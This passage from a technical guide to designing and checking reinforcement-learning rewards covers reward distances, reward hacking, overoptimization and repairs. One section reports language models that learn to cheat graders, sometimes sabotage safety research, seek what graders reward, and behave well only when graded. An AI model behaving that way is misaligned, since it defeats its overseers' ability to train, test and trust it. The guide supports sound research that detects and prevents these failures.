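Muslimani and colleagues first tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between two finished rewards. Eleven practitioners saw 12 ranked trajectories from the Hungry-Thirsty grid and had to pick the reward that fitted the ranking better. They made four choices with the rewards alone, four with the coefficient added, and four with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

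| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 661 seconds |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 334 seconds |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 393 seconds |

Without the coefficient, six of the 11 did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the times exclude ranking the trajectories. The ranking also came from the task metric, the same measure the researchers used to judge the trained agents. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, so 93% is probably optimistic.

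The second study was the Lunar Lander experiment described earlier, where the landing rate was 63% with rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% with rewards from the other five. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks only for an improvement, but would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. Even the group with the coefficient fell well short of the task's standard reward, which led to a successful landing every time.

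Tuning by hand had taken dozens of adjustments, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program find the weights. The coefficient changes only when a pair switches order, so it can't guide gradual improvement, and they replaced it with a smooth approximation. Using 148 comparisons by one expert, the program found weights that led to a landing rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the usual Bradley-Terry method, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten training runs per method.

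The approximation did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where it learned to reward speed from 1,429 comparisons of laps. Its agents averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for those of the usual method. The usual method puts heavy weight on comparisons that the reward can't fit, and these cancelled out much of what it learned from the others. But once a program has fitted a reward to a set of comparisons, a high coefficient on the same set is no longer evidence that the reward is good, so the designer has to keep some comparisons back for the check.

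### Distances between reward functions

A ranking of a dozen trajectories covers little of what an agent might do. If the designer has a second reward function to serve as a reference, a program can compare the two on thousands of individual steps. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because scaling and potential-based shaping change the numbers but not the best policies. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, ignores both kinds of difference. It first replaces each reward R with

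C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the average falls by exactly the same amount, so C doesn't change. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and the distance is

D = √[ (1 − ρ)/2 ].

The distance D between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale and potential-based shaping, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Gleave and colleagues prove that when D is small, an agent that optimises one reward does almost as well on the other as an agent that optimises that one, provided that the sample used to compute D covers the steps both agents would take. This holds even if the environment later changes. In one example, two rewards on a grid with a cliff have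 the same best policy when every move works as intended, so watching a trained agent would show no difference. Their distance is 0.27 because only one of them makes the agent keep away from the edge when it might slip.

The condition about the sample is essential. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward they called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using steps from an agent that moves at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two:

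| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than the reward learned from comparisons when checked on the random or expert steps, yet agents trained on Mirage do worst of all. The random agent rarely gets around the wall to the remote spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture often gets around the wall and then wanders, so its steps reveal the problem.

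Another difficulty is that drawing states independently produces many impossible steps, such as jumping across the maze in one move. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward may give these steps meaningless values because they never appeared in its training data. Its alternative, DARD, uses information about which steps can follow one another.

The distances in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also ignore differences between rewards that average out. Suppose an action leads to one of two cells with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the first cell and 0 for the second is worth the same to the agent as 5 for both. A STARC distance removes such differences along with shaping, scales both rewards to the same size and measures the remaining difference. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.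 Skalse and colleagues also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible.

In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimated distance to the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the candidates sensibly, but their absolute size meant little.

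All these distances need a reference reward, which most designers lack. They are useful when the task metric is a reward but is too sparse or slow to train on, and the designer wants to know whether a faster substitute has changed the task. They can also compare several reward models trained on different data. Gleave and colleagues suggest that models that agree closely are more likely to be right, though models trained on the same people's judgements may share mistakes.

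### Low error on the data, bad behaviour after training

Accuracy on unseen data isn't enough to show that training on a learned reward will produce a good policy. In 2025, Fluri and colleagues showed theoretically that a learned reward can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues explain that this can happen because the average depends on how often each situation occurs in the data, and training changes those frequencies.

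Suppose an agent can follow any of 1,000 trajectories, which are equally common in the data and have true returns between 0 and 1. The learned reward gives the correct return for 999 of them, but gives a return of 2 for one whose true return is 0. Its average error is 0.002, yet an agent that maximises it will choose that trajectory every time. More data from the same source would help only if it corrected that mistake.

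In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a robot reward model in current use. A simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers, and the model, Robometer, scored its attempts from camera images. Robometer was accurate by the usual measure. Given one success and one failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Such failures were a minority, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

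Training against Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to about 27% but also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success slightly more and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. Checking only the model's accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed this problem. The same policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials.

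Luo and colleagues propose a check that would have caught this before training. The designer runs the initial policy, groups its attempts by outcome and computes each group's average reward. Gentle training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most of the other failures scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though wrong-drawer failures scored lower on average than successes.

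Sometimes an outcome can replace only one other outcome. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, and it chose between the cubes mainly by their position. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Luo and colleagues predicted the result for three arrangements of the cubes. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they flagged and disappeared in the other two.

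The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by hand, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the nine studies covered only two tasks, and the researchers already knew which kind of failure to look for.

### A checklist before training

The eight sanity checks for hand-written rewards take only a pencil and should come first. The comparison of trajectories can then follow these steps:

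1. **Collect about a dozen trajectories that differ in kind.** They should include a clean success, a slow success, doing nothing, stopping halfway, every known failure and any cheap trick the designer can think of. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, scores from 12 trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200, but a more complicated task may need more. Agents partly trained on several different rewards are a good source. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their 500 test trajectories from agents training on the true reward, which is fine for a benchmark but may leave out the tricks that a faulty reward encourages.
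2. **Start them all from the same state**, and repeat the comparison in the hardest layout the agent will face.
3. **Add gambles**, such as a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once.
4. **Have someone rank everything before seeing the returns**, so that the numbers don't influence the ranking.
5. **Compute the returns with the reward the agent will actually receive**, after any clipping and with the task's discount factor.
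6. **Look at every reversed pair.** Where the right order is obvious, the coefficient should be 1. Where people would disagree with each other, a lower score is normal. Without ties, a score of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are in the wrong order, and if one of those pairs ranks a crash above a safe stop, the reward needs fixing whatever the score. No study has established a score above which training is safe.
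7. **For a learned reward, also run the initial policy** and compare the average rewards of its different kinds of failure.

An agent may still be unable to learn from a reward with a perfect score because the reward is too sparse. Any mistakes in the person's ranking also carry over into the comparison. The comparison covers only behaviour that somebody thought to include or that an existing agent has shown, so it can miss failures that appear only under strong optimisation.

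## Detecting and repairing a reward that is being exploited

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an agent finding behaviour that nobody had thought to check for. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. They assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and time its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

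This is reward hacking, because the boat earned a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The checks in the previous section could easily have missed it. A boat that finishes the course hits more targets than one that stops halfway, and both hit more than one that never leaves the start. The ranking goes wrong only if the list includes circling in the lagoon, and nobody knew about the lagoon. In the Google DeepMind article that described the flipped Lego brick, Krakovna and colleagues classify the targets as a shaping reward that isn't potential-based. The boat could therefore collect it repeatedly, as the circling bicycle did.

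### When one reward can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when training on a substitute reward could make the true return worse. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In words, switching from π to π′ improves one return and lowers the other. If no two policies disagree in this way, the rewards are unhackable.

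Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in the table are the rooms' values, in that order.

| Value to the owner | Robot's reward | Hackable? | Choice that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

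In the first row, leaving out one room is harmless, but leaving out two is not. Ignoring differences between rooms is harmless as long as no room is worth more than the other two combined.

Even the safe rows are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, the robot could roll a die, clean the whole house on a six and otherwise do nothing. On average, this is worth 3/6, or 0.5, to the owner and earns a reward of 2/6, or 0.33. Always cleaning just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but earns no reward, so the robot gets more reward for rolling the die even though the owner would prefer a clean kitchen every time.

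The same construction works in general. Whenever two rewards give a policy different values, relative to the best and worst policies, some mixture of the best and the worst falls between those values, so the two rewards rank the mixture and the policy in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that are close to optimal, or close to deterministic, are considered.

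The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, such as the eight ways of choosing which rooms to clean. There is always a substitute that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't score them all equally. The original theorem required only that two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that these visit counts, viewed as points in space, don't all lie on one line.

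Most trained agents choose from a continuous range of policies, so nearly every simplified reward is hackable in this sense. But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a disagreement in either direction, including when the reward undervalues a policy that the designer would value highly. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward undervalues solving climate change, but the robot will not find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem shows that a harmful change is possible but does not estimate how likely training is to find it.

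### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how often training finds a way to exploit a faulty reward. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: driving automated cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, then scored the agents on the true reward.

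| Fault | Example | Rewards tested | True return fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Penalty for changing lanes is too small | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed replaces average travel time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured in too few places | Speed counts only near the point where cars merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars from a side road have to join a motorway, and the faulty reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge smoothly, but agents with larger ones stopped the automated car on the side road and left it there. Stopping the car can raise the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 17 metres per second, the average is 17. If the waiting car never moves and the others continue at 20, the average is 400/21, or about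 19. But the average travel time gets much worse, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen speed and travel time improve together, with no warning of the change at the next size up. Pan and colleagues found similar harm when they increased other abilities. Finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true return while the reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, a reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement had looked harmless at every network size, but it lowered the true return once training went on long enough.

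The flaws in these rewards were not obvious, because in most cases the faulty and true returns were positively correlated, even among runs of agents that had learned to exploit the difference. A strong correlation before training is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Some of the harm depends on which reward is accepted as the true one. In the insulin task, the faulty reward measured medical risk and the true one measured the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks lowered the risk but gave so much extra insulin that the total cost rose. Many doctors would call that a success. Pan and colleagues used the patient's costs as the standard because some patients can't afford the safest treatment, but choosing whose objective counts is a decision that training can't make.

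### How far a learned reward can be pushed

When a model is trained on a learned reward, its true score often rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

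They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far the result had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies make the same choices with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

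best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83, and the best of 148 gives the maximum of 1.00. The best of 60,000 gives only 0.66, although the small reward model scores that answer higher than the other two.

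Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would select partly for quality and partly for noise. If the gold score and the noise varied equally, the gold score would rise half as fast as the model's score, but it would keep rising. A fall means the errors are worse than this. For example, some unusual answers may get scores far above their quality, and stronger optimisation finds them.

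Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so it didn't exploit the reward model more. Pan and colleagues found a different pattern with larger networks, and neither pattern will necessarily carry over to a new task.

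These were GPT-3 models, and a gold model is only a substitute for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Doing without a separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for these methods' preference for long answers didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

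### Language models that learn what the grader wants

Answer checks and software tests avoid a learned reward's errors, but a language model can still learn to pass them without doing the work. Since 2025, there has been concern that learning to cheat in this way also affects the model's other behaviour. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training a model on text about ways to cheat, then on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced these effects on other behaviour, even though the model still cheated.

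Beyond individual tricks, a model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hack its reward without thinking about a grader, for instance by skipping difficult tests out of habit, while a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray piece of text suggested that the grader rewarded even ones.

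Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to measure this, because a model can act on beliefs it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the beliefs:

1. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages stating that graders prefer one programming style and that users prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
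3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates. If the copy that believes graders like the first style uses it 80% of the time and the other copy uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Swapping the preferences cancels out any existing bias the model had toward one style.

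They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether it disagreed with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, where completing a task meant breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. To check the method, they measured a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

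The result doesn't hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the independent researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that eliciting reward hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, and that a tendency to hack spread across programming problems much more readily in one family of models than in another. A designer should therefore test their own model instead of relying on results for a different one.

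The variety of the training tasks may explain some of these differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 training runs are spread over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in about 1,000 runs. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in only about ten. Finding out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 runs in both cases. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

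If the graders are accurate, doing what the user asked also earns reward on every task, so training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour seeking reward over following the user's request. Seeking reward has an advantage on tasks where the grader is wrong, because only the reward-seeker is rewarded there. Repairing faulty graders therefore matters more when a model trains on many tasks, even if each fault affects only a few of them.

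### Plot the reward against the task metric

As with shaping and exploration bonuses, the first sign of exploitation is usually a training reward that keeps rising while the task metric stalls or falls. To detect this, the designer needs a metric that the agent isn't training on and that doesn't share the reward's weaknesses, which rules out a second copy of the same judge. For CoastRunners, the metric could be the share of races finished, which would have been near zero even when the score was very high.

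If the metric requires human judgement, the designer can apply it to a sample of runs at regular intervals and save a copy of the policy each time. The intervals should be short because Pan and colleagues' agents changed abruptly, and the smooth curve before the change did not predict it. The designer should also repeat the check after any increase in network size, training time or the precision of the agent's actions.

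Using the metric to choose among saved policies is a mild form of best-of-n sampling. With five candidates this hardly matters, but with thousands, the winner may exploit the metric. A few resource-intensive evaluations are worth keeping for the end.

### Read the runs that score highest

The curves show that something is wrong but don't identify the problem. To find it, the designer should watch or read the runs with the highest reward, because successful exploits are concentrated there. The designer should then check a random sample to estimate how common the exploit is. If 5% of runs contain it, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one such run.

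A program can help choose which policies need a closer look. Pan and colleagues started with a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, and measured how differently a new policy acted in the same situations. They tested three such measures on five sets of policies. Random guessing would rank a problematic policy above an acceptable one 50% of the time. In the pandemic task, the average difference from the trusted policy did so only 45% of the time, while the spread between the largest and smallest differences did so 88% of the time. In another task the average did better than the spread, and every measure scored below 60% on at least one of the five sets. These numbers are rough because each set had only 10 to 23 policies, but none of the measures is good enough to replace human review.

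### Is it the reward, the environment or the learner?

Adding a penalty for an exploit is often the wrong repair, because the fault may not be in the reward.

The designer can first ask whether the behaviour would be possible in the real task. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded some agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running, so they survived without doing anything. The reward was reasonable, and the simulator needed fixing.

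If the behaviour is possible in the real task, the next step is to compare its return with that of an episode that completes the task as intended, using the same discount factor and clipping as in training. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scores more than finishing the race, so the reward is at fault, and a better learning algorithm would only make the agent circle more efficiently.

If an honest success has a higher return than the exploit, the problem is probably in the learning rather than the reward. For example, the car described earlier learns to stay parked even though its crash penalty is accurate. It needs an easier start, and a penalty for parking would distort a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues mention a subtler case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead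 of looking for the coin. Its reward was correct, and the remedy is to put the coin in different places during training.

### Correcting what the reward measures

When the reward is at fault, the most direct repair is to measure the intended outcome. The boat would be rewarded for finishing quickly, and the merging cars for a short average travel time instead of a high average speed. This is the only repair on the list that can remove the agent's incentive completely, and it takes little work if a program can measure the outcome. However, the agent then has to train again and may find another loophole. The designer should add every exploit to the set of ranked trajectories, so that a later revision can't bring it back unnoticed.

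Penalizing the particular trick is a weaker repair. If the boat loses points for circling in the lagoon, it may find another group of targets. With a language model, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what is rewarded, and a model that has learned not to get caught behaves like an honest one whenever it is graded. It seems safer to fix the grader and restart from a version saved before the exploit appeared, although this discards some training.

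*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the written reward and corrects it with human feedback. Under the conditions of its theorem, switching from a reference policy to the policy that is best under the repaired reward can't raise the repaired return while lowering the true return, so the two rewards are not hackable for this pair of policies. This guarantee is much narrower than safety over all policies, which Skalse and colleagues showed to be unattainable, but it covers the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to replace an existing policy.

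### Limiting drift and stopping early

If the designer can't say exactly what is wrong with the reward, the alternative is to optimise it less. A common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy π₀:

r′ = r − λ · log[ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ].

The penalty is positive when the agent takes an action more often than the trusted policy would, and on average it equals λ times the KL divergence. A large λ keeps the agent close to behaviour that people have already seen.

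Gao and colleagues tested this in their reinforcement learning experiments. At every penalty strength tested, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also let the small reward model's score rise higher for the same gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a designer who can measure the true score can do just as well by stopping at the peak. The penalty is still useful when the designer can't measure the true score often enough to find the peak.

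Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a small, well-aimed change can alter an agent's behaviour substantially and a large change in wording may have no important effect. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a distance limit that suits one method can't be copied to the other.

Stopping early takes almost no extra work, because the designer only has to keep the saved policy that scores best on the task metric. But neither method fixes the reward, and both give up any real improvement that further optimization would have brought. They also can't help if the exploit is the first thing the agent learns, as it might be for a boat that starts next to the lagoon.

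### More reward models and fresh labels

A designer can use several reward models to check each other, training them on different data or from different random starting points and giving the agent the lowest of their scores. If three models score an exploit at 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent gets 0.1 and has little reason to repeat it. Pan and colleagues suggest training against a distribution of rewards for this reason, though they didn't test it. The extra models take more compute to train and run, and taking the lowest score also discourages unusual answers that happen to be good. The method fails when the models share a mistake, as do the panels of judges in an earlier section.

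Fresh human labels address the shared mistakes, since they can cover the behaviour that the agent has just discovered. The evidence for fresh labels is stronger. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiments and in the robot tasks with image classifiers, rewards worked when they were updated during training but failed when they were trained only once. Gao and colleagues' comparison of new data with repeated passes over old data supports this. OpenAI suggests that even a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Labelling takes people's time throughout training, and it can't correct a fault that people don't notice, as when the robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

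### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these repairs start after somebody has noticed a problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to prevent some problems before anyone notices them. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind when writing it.

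In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target, so she never thinks about lava. When the robot later meets lava, it has no reason to go round it if it takes the reward literally. But a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps. Her choice of reward is therefore not evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid lava, and the robot can work this out.

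The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true weights, w̃ the written ones, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, such as the number of steps on grass. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃),

where β is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one of them, the robot works out the best behaviour for the written reward on the training map, pretends that Alice demonstrated this behaviour β times, and applies the maximum-entropy method from the section on learning from people.

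The robot then draws several likely rewards and picks the route whose worst return among them is highest. Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step on dirt costs 1. A short route has three steps on dirt and two on lava, and a detour has nine steps on dirt. The robot has drawn three rewards, which differ only in the value of a step on lava:

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth −1 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
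|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | −3 | 15 | 37 | 16.3 | −3 |
| Detour on dirt | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A robot that maximised the average would cross the lava, while one that considers the worst case takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on random grid maps where 5% of the cells were lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot became more likely to mistake a lava cell for a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference, because it had to find weights that explained behaviour based on the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain those weights were. In another test, two sensors agreed about every cell in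 training but disagreed about lava, and the cautious robot chose the target that both sensors recognised.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar cases, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because without one, adding a constant to a feature can change which route looks safest. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a set of baseline features as one of several ways to plan cautiously. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, the average features from training worked best as the baseline.

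So far the evidence comes from small grids with rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method has to solve many planning problems, and it needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. For example, if the terrain were described only by its colour, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express what Alice wants.

The same point applies to learned rewards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the true reward ambiguous in another. A designer who knows where the agent will work can reduce this ambiguity by collecting feedback in several environments. In Alice's case, a single training map with lava would have shown her that the reward was incomplete.
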